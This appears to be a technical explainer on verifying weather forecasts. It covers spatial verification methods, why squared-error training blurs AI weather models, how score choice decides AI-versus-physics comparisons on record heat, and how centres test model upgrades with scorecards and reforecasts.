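By 2007 researchers had proposed so many of these methods that it was unclear how they related to one another. The Spatial Forecast Verification Methods Intercomparison Project (ICP) gave the methods' developers the same cases to score. These included ellipses representing areas of rain, a real rain map that the organisers had shifted by known amounts, and real forecasts from three models for nine days in spring 2005.

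In *Intercomparison of spatial forecast verification methods* (2009), Gilleland, Ahijevych and colleagues sorted most methods into two families. Filtering methods, such as the FSS, smooth the maps or separate them into spatial scales. Displacement methods compare objects or deform the whole field. Every method gave considerably more information than the traditional scores, but it remained unclear which to use for which purpose.

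The artificial cases were the most informative because the organisers knew exactly what was wrong with each forecast. *Analyzing the Image Warp Forecast Verification Method on Precipitation Fields* (2010) reports that one deformation method handled them with "nearly exact precision". Methods still disagreed about which errors were worst. Gilleland (2014), in *What we learned from the Spatial Forecast Verification Inter-Comparison Project (ICP)*, compares rankings of five misplaced ellipses. The one 200 grid cells too far to the right came last under both MODE and a distance measure, but second under a score based on field deformation. No calculation can settle whether a distant storm of the right size is worse than a closer one that is far too big, because the answer depends on the user.

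Human experts did not provide a clear standard either, and Gilleland describes subjective evaluation as "fraught with difficulties". The real cases also covered only the fairly flat central United States, and gridded analyses were assumed to be the truth.

MesoVICT, the second phase, moved to the Alps and extended the work to wind, ensembles and errors in the observations. It compared forecasts with a University of Vienna analysis that uses no model's short forecast, so no centre had the advantage of being scored against a reference made with its own model. The project, which ended in 2019, produced versions of the FSS for wind and of SAL for ensembles. Dorninger (2020), in *MET and MesoVICT*, concluded that there was "still a (long) way to go" on complex terrain, ensembles and routine use by weather services.

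### Why AI weather models blur their forecasts

The double penalty affects AI weather models more directly, because developers often train them to minimise squared error. Suppose a model's inputs indicate that 10 mm of rain will fall on every cell in one of two groups of ten, with each group equally likely. If the model forecasts 10 mm for one group and none for the other, its total squared error is 0 half the time and 2,000 half the time, or 1,000 on average. If it forecasts 5 mm for all twenty cells, the error is always 20 × 5² = 500. Training therefore pushes the model towards forecasting widespread moderate rain, even though each cell will get either 10 mm or none.

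Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general rule. Let the real weather pattern have a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the real pattern. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sr

which is smallest when s = r. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 1, the same as climatology, while a forecast with half the real variation has an error of 0.75. Small features lose their predictability first, so the model smooths them most.

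The team measured this in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with a grid spacing of about 28 km. Its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variance at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter wavelengths.

Their remedy changes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. They first separate each map into waves of different lengths. For one wavelength, let a be the forecast amplitude, b the real amplitude and c the correlation between the two patterns. The squared error is then

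(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The second term becomes smaller when the model reduces a, which is the incentive to smooth. The new loss replaces ab in that term with the larger of a² and b²:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, halving the amplitude lowers the old loss from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new one from 1 to 1.25. Under the new loss, the model does best with the right amplitude, however well it can place the waves.

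Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with this loss in about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year for training a similar model from scratch. They report that the finest realistic scale improved from 1,250 to 160 km, but the two figures are based on different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model loses variance, and the second is the scale at which the retrained model starts to have too much, because it adds small-scale noise in long forecasts.

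Retraining most clearly improved forecasts of tropical cyclones. In the summer of 2022 both versions placed the storms equally well, but the original made them too weak, and this error grew with lead time. The retrained version made them about as strong as in ECMWF's analyses, which are themselves somewhat too weak. It also forecast strong winds over land more realistically. Temperature extremes near the ground hardly changed, because terrain height largely determines the fine detail of temperature. Smoothing is therefore probably not the main reason for AI errors on record heat.

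Probability scores improved too, but the new loss explains only part of the improvement. The team made a simple ensemble by combining forecasts from nine successive start times. For 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead, the CRPS fell from 84.3 to 80.5. Giving GraphCast the same extra training with ordinary squared error lowered it to 82.1, so more than half of the improvement came from training for longer. That version's forecasts remained as blurred as the original's, which is stronger evidence that the new loss produced the sharper detail.

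The method helped little with rain and made rain forecasts worse at short lead times. Rain is patchy and never negative, so waves describe it badly.

Another solution is to use generative models, which produce many different detailed forecasts, so no single one has to average over the possibilities. *SwAIther-Precip* (Assouline, Koch and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to add kilometre-scale detail to ECMWF's AI rain forecasts for Switzerland. The results have realistic variation down to about 4 km for up to five days ahead. But another network first corrects the forecast and gives a single answer, and this step loses variation at scales of 20 to 100 km, probably for the same reason GraphCast does.

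### AI and physics on extreme rain

Cell-by-cell scores can make an AI model with blurred forecasts look better than a detailed physics-based model. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, tested how much this matters by comparing GraphCast with HRRR, an American physics-based model with a grid spacing of 3 km. They checked 973 forecasts between January 2022 and August 2024 against six-hour rainfall at weather stations across the United States.

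One approach treats all the forecast values in a window around each station as members of an ensemble and scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A second version of the score counts only amounts above a high threshold, which six-hour rainfall at that station exceeds 1% of the time.

| Forecast values compared | All amounts | Extreme amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest cell only | HRRR better for 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at every lead time |
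| Windows of similar area | HRRR better at every lead time | HRRR better at short lead times only |

The double penalty probably explains much of GraphCast's advantage on extremes when forecasts are scored at the nearest grid cell. GraphCast forecast heavy rain far less often than it occurred, while HRRR forecast it at about the right frequency but sometimes in the wrong place. HRRR's advantage at short lead times when forecasts are scored over windows may come from its use of radar data. For the rarest 0.1% of rainfall amounts, HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead and only with the larger windows.

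Comparing the models over windows also introduces a bias, which favours HRRR. An area of about 21 by 27 km contains 63 HRRR cells but one GraphCast cell, so the CRPS compares a 63-member ensemble with a single forecast. Ensembles usually score better, even when their members come from neighbouring cells. Loveday and Hertneky accept this because they want to test each model as a forecaster would use it, by looking at the area around a place. A researcher who wants to know which model represents heavy rain better would first put both on the same grid.

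### The gap for probability forecasts

Most spatial methods were built for single forecasts, although weather centres now rely on ensembles. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) finds "a clear lack of methods" for the spatial verification of probability forecasts.

Scoring the probability at each place separately does not test whether a forecast correctly predicts how the weather in different places is related. Suppose two ensembles both give each of two neighbouring towns a 50% chance of heavy rain. In the first, half the members have heavy rain in both towns and the rest have none. In the second, every member has heavy rain in exactly one town. Both ensembles get the same Brier score in each town, but an emergency service with one rescue team needs to know which is right, because only the first includes a chance that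 both towns flood at once.

Skok and Pic have begun to build test cases for this problem. Earlier artificial cases, including those of the ICP and MesoVICT, contained only single forecasts. The new set has 20 probability forecasts and 11 single ones along a line of 101 points, with features that researchers can shift, widen or make noisier by known amounts. Skok and Pic also show how to generate ensembles with identical probabilities at every point, some with smooth members and others with rough ones, so that developers can test whether a score can distinguish them. The set is one-dimensional, unlike real weather maps, and Skok and Pic describe it as the first part of a larger one.

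## How the choice of score decides whether AI or physics wins on record heat

Training on squared error makes AI weather models smooth out rain and understate extreme temperatures. In 2026 this led to a dispute over whether physics-based models are still better at forecasting record heat. Several teams tested many of the same models and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

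### The evidence for physics

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, a single physics-based forecast that ECMWF runs on a fine grid. They used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each land grid cell in each calendar month. Anything beyond those limits in 2020 counted as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for many heat records because every cell and time counts separately.

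Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the smaller root mean square error at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts fell further short the more the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that AI forecasts have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme weather in the training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

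### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the occasions when a record fell creates a problem that Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. Suppose the record at some place is 38°C, and a certain weather pattern brings 40°C on 10% of days and 34°C on the rest. Three forecasters who know this would get the following mean squared errors:

| Forecast | All days | Record days only |
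|---|---|---|
| The average, 34.6°C | 3.24 | 29.2 |
| Always 40°C | 32.4 | 0 |
| One possible outcome, drawn at random | 6.48 | 32.4 |

A forecaster who always predicts 40°C is wrong on nine days out of ten but gets a perfect score on record days, because a score that counts only those days ignores false alarms.

Like the first forecaster, a model trained on squared error predicts an average, so here it would never forecast a record. A single physics run is more like the third forecaster because it produces one possible outcome. Such runs forecast records about as often as they occur and correctly forecast some of them by luck.

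Critics of Zhang's study have stressed this difference between averages and outcomes. The difference explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it cannot by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on record heat. Given the same information, a random draw from the possible outcomes has a larger squared error than their average, even on record days, because the draw adds its own scatter. So HRES must also have had better information, leaned towards extremes or gained from the reference data.

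The growing shortfall is weaker evidence of a cap than it looks. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that even an ideal forecast of the average falls short on days chosen for their extreme outcomes, and that the shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises. For example, if possible temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, the average forecast is about 3.1°C too low on days above 40°C and 4.7°C too low on days above 42°C. However, a random draw from the same distribution would fall short by the same amounts on average, and HRES fell short by much less than the AI models did, so the gap between them still needs an explanation.

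Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran checks that avoid it. They counted false alarms as well as misses, and they compared errors on occasions when both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better in these checks too.

### How the reference affects the result

The choice of dataset to treat as the truth explains part of the result. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 both to pick the records and to score the AI models, but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. When an error made ERA5 too hot, the day was more likely to qualify as a record, and the error then counted against the AI models but not against HRES.

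Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the comparison on a coarser grid. They kept the same ERA5 heat records from 2020 and changed only the data used to measure errors. Two days ahead, the root mean square errors were:

| Model | Against ERA5 | Against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C |

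All three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, which they trained on, but lose to HRES when scored against the analysis from its own forecasting system. The ranking also reversed when both an AI model and HRES had forecast a heat record, so the forecaster's dilemma cannot be the whole explanation.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and real-time versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, and HRES did better again. But that reference was ECMWF's analysis. Their wind result is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records against both references.

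### Rankings that reverse with the score

In October 2026 Biegert and colleagues, whose team included Zhang, tested how much the score matters when everything else stays the same. They compared HRES with real-time versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, a Microsoft model. All four started from ECMWF's analysis, and the team scored them against it for 708 start times in 2022, with lead times of one to ten days. Over land, the ranking on records depended on the score:

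- Squared error on observed records only: HRES was generally best at every lead time, as in Zhang's study.
- A weighted squared error that also counts false alarms: HRES was the worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.
- A weighted potential CRPS, which converts each forecast into probabilities before scoring it: HRES was best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage later.

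The models made opposite kinds of mistake. For heat records over land, with all lead times combined, the results were:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but about two thirds of its record forecasts were false alarms. A score that ignores false alarms therefore leaves out HRES's main weakness.

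The weighted squared error has the opposite tendency. If x and y are the forecast and observed temperatures minus the record, the penalty is y² for a miss and x² − 2xy for a false alarm. With a record of 40°C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39°C when 41°C occurs, but 1 + 2 = 3 for forecasting 41°C when 39°C occurs. A forecaster choosing between those two temperatures would minimize the expected penalty by forecasting 41°C only when its probability was above 75%. A health service preparing for a heatwave would probably want a warning at a much lower probability. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total on this score for heat records, so much of its poor ranking comes from a penalty that many users would not choose.

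The result also depends on the area covered. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora beat HRES on heat records at every lead time, even on the score that counts only observed records.

### Potential CRPS

The potential CRPS, which Gneiting and colleagues proposed, makes unlike forecasts comparable by turning each one into a probability forecast in the same way. The calculation treats each place, quantity and lead time separately:

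1. Sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest.
2. For each possible temperature, use the fitting procedure behind CORP reliability diagrams to estimate how often the outcome was at or below it, so that this frequency never rises as the forecast gets warmer.
3. Combine the fitted frequencies into a probability distribution for each case, and average the CRPS of these distributions.

Only the order of the forecasts affects potential CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and gave three forecasters the same information. One stated the mean of the possible outcomes, another the median, and the third a value with a 90% chance of not being exceeded. Their root mean square errors were 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46, but all three had a potential CRPS of 3.52. Understating every heatwave therefore doesn't worsen a model's score, as long as its warmer forecasts still go with warmer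 weather.

Verifiers can focus on records by using a threshold-weighted CRPS, which keeps every case but adds up the score only over temperatures beyond the record. For heat, they replace every forecast or observed temperature below the record with the record, then calculate the CRPS as usual. Suppose the record is 40°C and three ensemble members predict 39, 41 and 43°C. They become 40, 41 and 43°C, and the score is 0.67 if the observed temperature is 42°C. It is also 0.67 if the observed temperature is 36°C, because the score penalizes the false alarm. An ensemble entirely below 40°C would score 2.0 in the first case and 0 in the second. If 42 and 36°C are the only possible outcomes, the first ensemble does better on average when the chance of 42°C is above one third. The score remains proper because the threshold comes from earlier data and not from the outcomes.

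Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* and applied them to forecasts for 2020. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every quantity and lead time they tested. Zhang concluded that AI models forecast records worse, and this result contradicts that only if "worse" means having less information about the records. A forecast that understates extremes can still contain plenty of information about them, yet mislead someone who takes its temperature at face value.

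The potential CRPS leaves out that second problem by design. Like CORP, it also fits its values to the same outcomes it scores, which makes the forecasts look better than they are. This matters especially for records, because the fitted distributions give no probability to outcomes more extreme than any in the data. When the team fitted the procedure to 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020, Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly kept their ranking at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the loss of accuracy generally grew at more extreme thresholds. The method also does not measure whether forecasts for neighbouring places, or for wind and pressure, are physically consistent.

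### Comparing full ensembles

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between averages and outcomes because the AI and physics-based forecasts are both probabilistic. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. It scores temperature forecasts over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, against ECMWF's operational analysis. It also includes a version of the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction called EMOS. The gains in the table are relative to the uncorrected physics-based ensemble at 72 hours.

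| Ensemble | CRPS gain | Brier score gain on heat records | Records above every member, all lead times | Records observed for each one forecast, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The physics-based ensemble had too little spread near the ground, which helps explain both this case and its high share of missed records.

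The share of record temperatures that exceeded every ensemble member is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because an ensemble with one extremely hot member would never miss a record. The EMOS version did well on this measure partly because it forecast records too often. The AI ensembles forecast records at nearly the observed frequency and had better Brier scores, which is much stronger evidence that they were more skilful.

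The AI ensembles did not keep their advantage with every reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score on records at 72 hours. Wessel and colleagues then used readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles won again by smaller margins, 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for WeatherGen. At the stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI member had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles therefore seem to have forecast record heat better that year, but comparison with ECMWF's analysis probably exaggerates their advantage.

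A model can also score better on records without forecasting better when records are broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ERA5 for 2022. In two-day forecasts of heat records, all four scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on the weighted CRPS. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from giving less probability to records that did not happen, and it was hardly better on those that did. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

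The study by Wessel and colleagues covers only heat and only one year. ECMWF has since given its physics-based ensemble a finer grid. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing AI ensembles too.

A verifier should establish whether each forecast is an average, a probability or one possible outcome before choosing a score. Squared error over all cases suits forecasts of an average, while the Brier score and CRPS suit probabilities, with extra weight on extremes if users need it. If one model predicts an average and another a possible outcome, the verifier should convert both into probabilities by the same method or compare their ensembles. In either case, the verifier should use earlier data to set the threshold for an extreme and keep cases without extremes in the sample.

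## Testing a new model version with parallel runs and reforecasts

Once or twice a year, weather centres decide whether a new version of their model should replace the current one. They can't base this decision on a single score, because a new version usually improves some forecasts and worsens others.

### From research tests to a parallel run

ECMWF calls each version of its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a cycle. A cycle takes nine to twelve months to prepare, as Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues describe in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (2018):

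1. Researchers test their changes separately, about 100 in all, against a control run of the existing model. They use a coarser grid than the operational one and 21 ensemble members instead of 51.
2. Coordinators merge the changes in stages and test each stage over a summer and a winter.
3. Researchers test the merged version on the full grid with the full ensemble.
4. The new version runs beside the old one on current weather. ECMWF first checks that it reproduces the research results exactly, to the last bit.
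5. ECMWF freezes the new version for one to three months, and users try out its forecasts.

The early tests need less than a tenth of the computing of the operational forecasts they stand in for. But if a fault appears only on the full grid, testers don't see it until 100 changes have gone in, which makes its cause hard to find.

According to *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026), ECMWF declared Cycle 50r1 ready in September 2025 and began the frozen phase on 19 February 2026. The cycle went live on 12 May. Until then, its forecasts were for testing only, and ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* prohibited using them in operations or passing them on.

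Buizza and colleagues call the final decision on whether to launch a new cycle a "judgement call". A cycle can qualify by improving forecasts, making the simulated atmosphere and oceans more realistic, or adding useful products, so ECMWF may launch one whose scores are no better. Without a fixed pass mark, ECMWF can weigh evidence that the scores leave out, but an outsider would find it hard to say when it should have rejected a cycle.

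### Scorecards and significance marks

Much of the evidence goes into a scorecard, a grid of coloured cells that each compare the two versions on one quantity, region, score and lead time. ECMWF's ensemble scorecards cover ten regions and five measures, including CRPS, anomaly correlation and spread, with separate blocks for scores against analyses and against observations. Blue means the new version is better, and red means it is worse. Changes in spread are purple or green, because a wider ensemble can be better or worse. A frame around a cell marks a statistically significant difference, usually at the 95% or 99.7% level.

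The usual significance test relies on both versions having forecast the same days. For each day, the verifier subtracts one version's error from the other's, which removes most of the variation between easy and difficult weather. If the daily differences have a standard deviation of s over n independent days, their average is significant at the 95% level when it is larger than about

1.96 × s / √n

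Suppose a new version reduces errors by 0.5% on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 4%. With 60 forecasts, the threshold for statistical significance is 1.0%, so the test would usually miss the improvement. With 400 forecasts, the threshold is 0.39%. Most single changes to a good model have effects of about 0.5%, so centres need hundreds of test forecasts.

The formula overstates significance when days are not independent, and successive forecasts often share the same weather pattern. A large scorecard also produces false marks. If two versions were equally good, about 50 of 1,000 cells would get a frame at the 95% level, and about three at the 99.7% level. These false marks tend to cluster, because errors at neighbouring heights and lead times are related, and a cluster looks more convincing than scattered cells. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification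 in Forecast Comparisons*, write that evaluators rarely quantify the sampling uncertainty of skill scores rigorously.

### Cycle 49r1

ECMWF introduced Cycle 49r1 on 12 November 2024. The upgrade added temperature readings from weather stations to the analysis, and a new way of randomly varying the model's physics gave the ensemble more spread near the ground. Shortly before the launch, Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues reported the test results in *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*.

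The largest gains were in the northern winter. The CRPS for temperature 2 m above the ground, measured against station readings for 75 forecasts, improved by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead. For wind speed at 10 m, the gains were 12% and 6%. The full ensemble scorecard drew on more than 400 forecasts between June 2022 and August 2024, and CRPS and anomaly correlation each improved in 73% of its comparisons. The benefits therefore went well beyond a few quantities, but a tiny improvement counts the same as one of 11% in that percentage, and a single better forecast of a warm air mass can improve several comparisons at once.

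Results in the tropics were mixed, especially when forecasts were verified against analyses. Roberts and colleagues trace some of the losses to interactions between the cycle's changes. The analysis used as the reference may also have contributed, since a new cycle changes both the analysis and the forecast, and a change in either can worsen the score. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that tropical scores are especially sensitive to how a centre makes its analysis. Buizza and colleagues had already admitted in 2018 that ECMWF might lack a consistent view of how to read such scores.

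ECMWF chose a compromise between the conflicting results. Before the launch, it reduced the assumed size of the errors in the short forecast used by the analysis by 16%, and the size of one type of perturbation to the ensemble's starting states by 15%.

The wider spread still caused problems. After the launch, ECMWF noticed that some members were producing rather extreme scenarios. In some members, the wind speed also did not match the height of the waves, according to ECMWF's user guide. CRPS could not have revealed this mismatch, because it scores each quantity separately.

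Cycle 50r1 cut the ensemble spread of 10 m wind by 15%. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling report in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* that the ensemble mean's errors for wind and rain fell by 1–2%, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for both got worse by up to 3%. When they allowed for representativeness error, the two cycles' wind scores became nearly equal, and the apparent worsening for rain halved.

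Station readings vary more than grid-cell averages do, so an ensemble that is too wide for the averages can score well against stations. Some of the 12% gain in wind forecasts in 2024 may have come from this effect. The extra spread still helps someone who wants the chance of strong wind at one station, but someone planning around individual members would have seen spurious storms. ECMWF accepted a slightly worse score to remove these storms.

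### Headline scores

A scorecard compares two model versions over a few seasons, so ECMWF uses a small set of headline scores to track progress over decades. ECMWF says its Technical Advisory Committee, which represents member and cooperating states, endorsed two primary and four supplementary scores in October 2010. Haiden, Richardson and colleagues describe two later additions, based on temperatures at weather stations, in *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*.

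One headline score is the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5°C, which fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. ECMWF has plotted another measure since 1981, the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height drops below 80%.

Such curves also rise and fall with the weather, since some years are easier to forecast than others. To separate the effect of the weather from that of changes to the model, ECMWF also makes forecasts with the fixed model version behind ERA5 and scores them for the same days. If both sets of scores fall, the weather was probably harder to predict. For example, the skill of ECMWF's rain forecasts began to decline in 2022, but so did the skill of the ERA5 forecasts. The gap between them has since returned almost to its highest level.

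Cycle 49r1 shows what the fixed yardstick adds. Haiden and colleagues found no clear improvement in the 80% measure, partly because variation within and between years hid it. But relative to ERA5, five-day ensemble forecasts reached their highest skill yet. Haiden and Chevallier say in *Forecast performance 2025* that the upgrade brought the largest gain in ensemble scores above the surface of any single upgrade since 2011.

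### Upgrading an AI ensemble

An AI model is harder to replace separately from changes in the analysis. ECMWF found that the first version of its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, made worse forecasts when it started from Cycle 50r1's analyses. ECMWF therefore launched version 2 on the same day as the new cycle, after training the model further on data that included prototype analyses from that cycle.

*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training with five months of these prototype data. Using only these data in the final stage of training worked poorly, because the model either fit them too closely or failed to learn the new behaviour. Mixing them with older operational analyses worked better.

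They then compared the versions in two ways. In the first comparison, the old AI model started from the old analysis and the new AI model from the new one, and each was scored against its own starting analysis. The new single-forecast model's errors for Arctic temperatures near the ground were up to 30% larger than the old model's. Cycle 50r1 represents snow on sea ice differently, and the AI model had not fully learned the resulting temperatures. In the second comparison, both models started from the new analysis and were scored against the same reference, and the new model did better. The AI ensemble showed the same pattern.

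The first comparison is closer to what users would experience on launch day, but its reference changes along with the model. The second shows whether the retraining worked, but it disadvantages the old model by starting it from states it never trained on. Scores against observations showed smaller losses near the ground. This is reassuring, but the scores are a weak test of the Arctic, where the problem is largest, because it has few stations.

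The new single-forecast model also smooths its forecasts less. This slightly worsened its squared error and anomaly correlation, but Chantry and colleagues considered the forecasts more useful.

### Forecasters' judgement and Germany's AICON

Forecasters can notice faults that don't show up in average scores. When testing Cycle 50r1, ECMWF looked at individual storms as well as scorecards and found that showers carried by onshore winds over Wales and the Baltic states now reached further inland.

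Germany's weather service, DWD, gave its forecasters a larger role in approving its AI model, AICON. The model ran around the clock from 2 September 2025 and entered full operational use on 2 March 2026. Between those dates, forecasters compared it almost daily with DWD's physics-based model, ICON, and with other models, as Göcke, Jacob and colleagues report in *AICON* (2026).

The forecasters found AICON about as good as ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure over central Europe. They also noticed that AICON tended to understate strong winds, handled rain along fronts better than showers, and sometimes exaggerated the influence of mountains. Göcke and colleagues give no figures for these judgements, so readers cannot tell how often forecasters preferred one model or how much they agreed.

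Scores for March 2025 to February 2026 were also mixed. AICON beat ICON on most quantities near the ground in the first few days of the forecast. It did worse on surface pressure beyond about two days and on the height of pressure levels, especially in winter.

The forecasters mainly examined the first three days of each forecast. After about 72 hours, AICON starts producing unrealistically heavy rain at the same few grid points along coasts, and the problem grows with lead time. Daily inspection therefore finds faults well, but only in the forecasts that people look at.

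Physics-based models normally give bit-for-bit identical results when someone repeats a run, which matters for auditing. DWD gave this up for AICON because it would have required much more computing. Instead, it packages the model with all its software so that others can repeat a run under the same conditions, though the results may not be exactly the same.

### Why centres run new models on old weather

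A parallel run of several months contains at most one winter and few rare storms. The old version's long record is of limited help because the new version may have different errors. Centres therefore make reforecasts by holding the new version fixed and running it from starting states for past dates, usually taken from a reanalysis.

ECMWF changed its reforecast dates with Cycle 49r1 and kept the new schedule for 50r1. Medium-range reforecasts now start every four days within each month, and sub-seasonal ones, which extend to 46 days, start on odd dates. The American centre NCEP ran daily reforecasts for version 12 of its Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFSv12), introduced in 2020. These had five members and extended to 16 days, except on Wednesdays, when they had 11 members and extended to 35 days.

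| Reforecast set | Years | Start dates per year | Members | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF medium-range | Previous 20 | 95 | 11 | 20,900 |
| ECMWF sub-seasonal | Previous 20 | 186 | 11 | 40,920 |
| GEFSv12 | 1989–2019 | Every day | 5, or 11 on Wednesdays | About 66,000 |

The best design depends on the purpose. Suppose a centre wants to estimate a temperature bias and can afford 200 runs. By the spread-error relation, the squared error of a reliable M-member ensemble's mean, apart from bias, averages σ²(1 + 1/M). Averaging over N independent dates gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of

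σ × √[(1 + 1/M) / N]

If σ is 3°C, the standard error is 0.70°C with ten members on each of 20 dates and 0.30°C with one member on each of 200 dates. Adding dates helps more than adding members because each date provides a new outcome, while extra members only repeat the forecast for the same outcome. Dates in different years are also better than consecutive days, which often share the same weather.

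The number of members matters more when the centre is estimating the model's own climatology, which is how often the model produces each kind of weather. This estimate doesn't require observed outcomes. At long lead times the members have drifted far apart, so each one adds almost as much information as a new date. ECMWF's medium-range set provides 8 × 20 × 11 = 1,760 values for most places in a given calendar month, and about 18 of them make up the most extreme 1%.

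ECMWF uses this climatology for its Extreme Forecast Index, which warns of unusual weather by comparing the current ensemble with what the model normally predicts. If the model is always 3°C too cold in some valley, a forecast of 33°C there may be a record for the model even though the valley has often been hotter. A forecaster who compared the forecast with past station readings would miss the warning.

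Testing forecasts of rare events requires reforecasts that cover many years and start frequently. A storm that hits a place once a decade will occur about twice in 20 years and three times in 31. If the forecasts start four days apart, only about one storm in four will have a forecast made exactly two days ahead. Adding ensemble members produces more forecasts of each storm but doesn't increase the number of storms in the sample.

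Reforecasts also provide evidence about the new version itself. For the sub-seasonal version of Cycle 50r1, ECMWF ran ten-member reforecasts starting on the first of each month from 1994 to 2021, a total of 336 start dates. It found improvements in the ocean and stratosphere but little change in forecasts of large-scale weather patterns over Europe and the Atlantic.

In a 2004 study, Thomas Hamill, Jeffrey Whitaker and Xue Wei produced 23 years of reforecasts with a 1998 version of the American model and used its past errors to correct forecasts of temperature and rain at stations across the United States. Their corrected forecasts for the second week were about as skilful as the operational forecasts for days 6 to 10. Correcting the rain forecasts required more past cases than correcting the temperature forecasts.

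In 2008 Renate Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker tested corrections based on 20 years of weekly autumn reforecasts from ECMWF. Corrected temperature forecasts four to five days ahead had as much skill as uncorrected forecasts one day ahead. Removing the average bias produced 60–80% of the improvement. At short lead times, the last 30 days of ordinary forecasts were enough to make the correction, but at longer lead times the reforecasts improved it. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gains today are probably smaller.

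### Poorer observations in earlier decades

Satellites and aircraft supplied far fewer observations in 1989 than they do now. Reforecasts of earlier years therefore start from less accurate states and tend to have larger errors than the same model's forecasts today. A verifier who pools all the years will underestimate the new version's skill.

The starting states can also introduce artificial changes. NCEP used one reanalysis for GEFSv12 reforecasts before 2000 and a different one afterwards, so a shift in bias around that year could come from the starting states rather than the model. Even a single reanalysis differs from the operational analysis, because it usually comes from an older model version. ECMWF uses 20 recent years, which limits the loss of accuracy but leaves fewer rare events.

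### The shortage of clean test years for AI models

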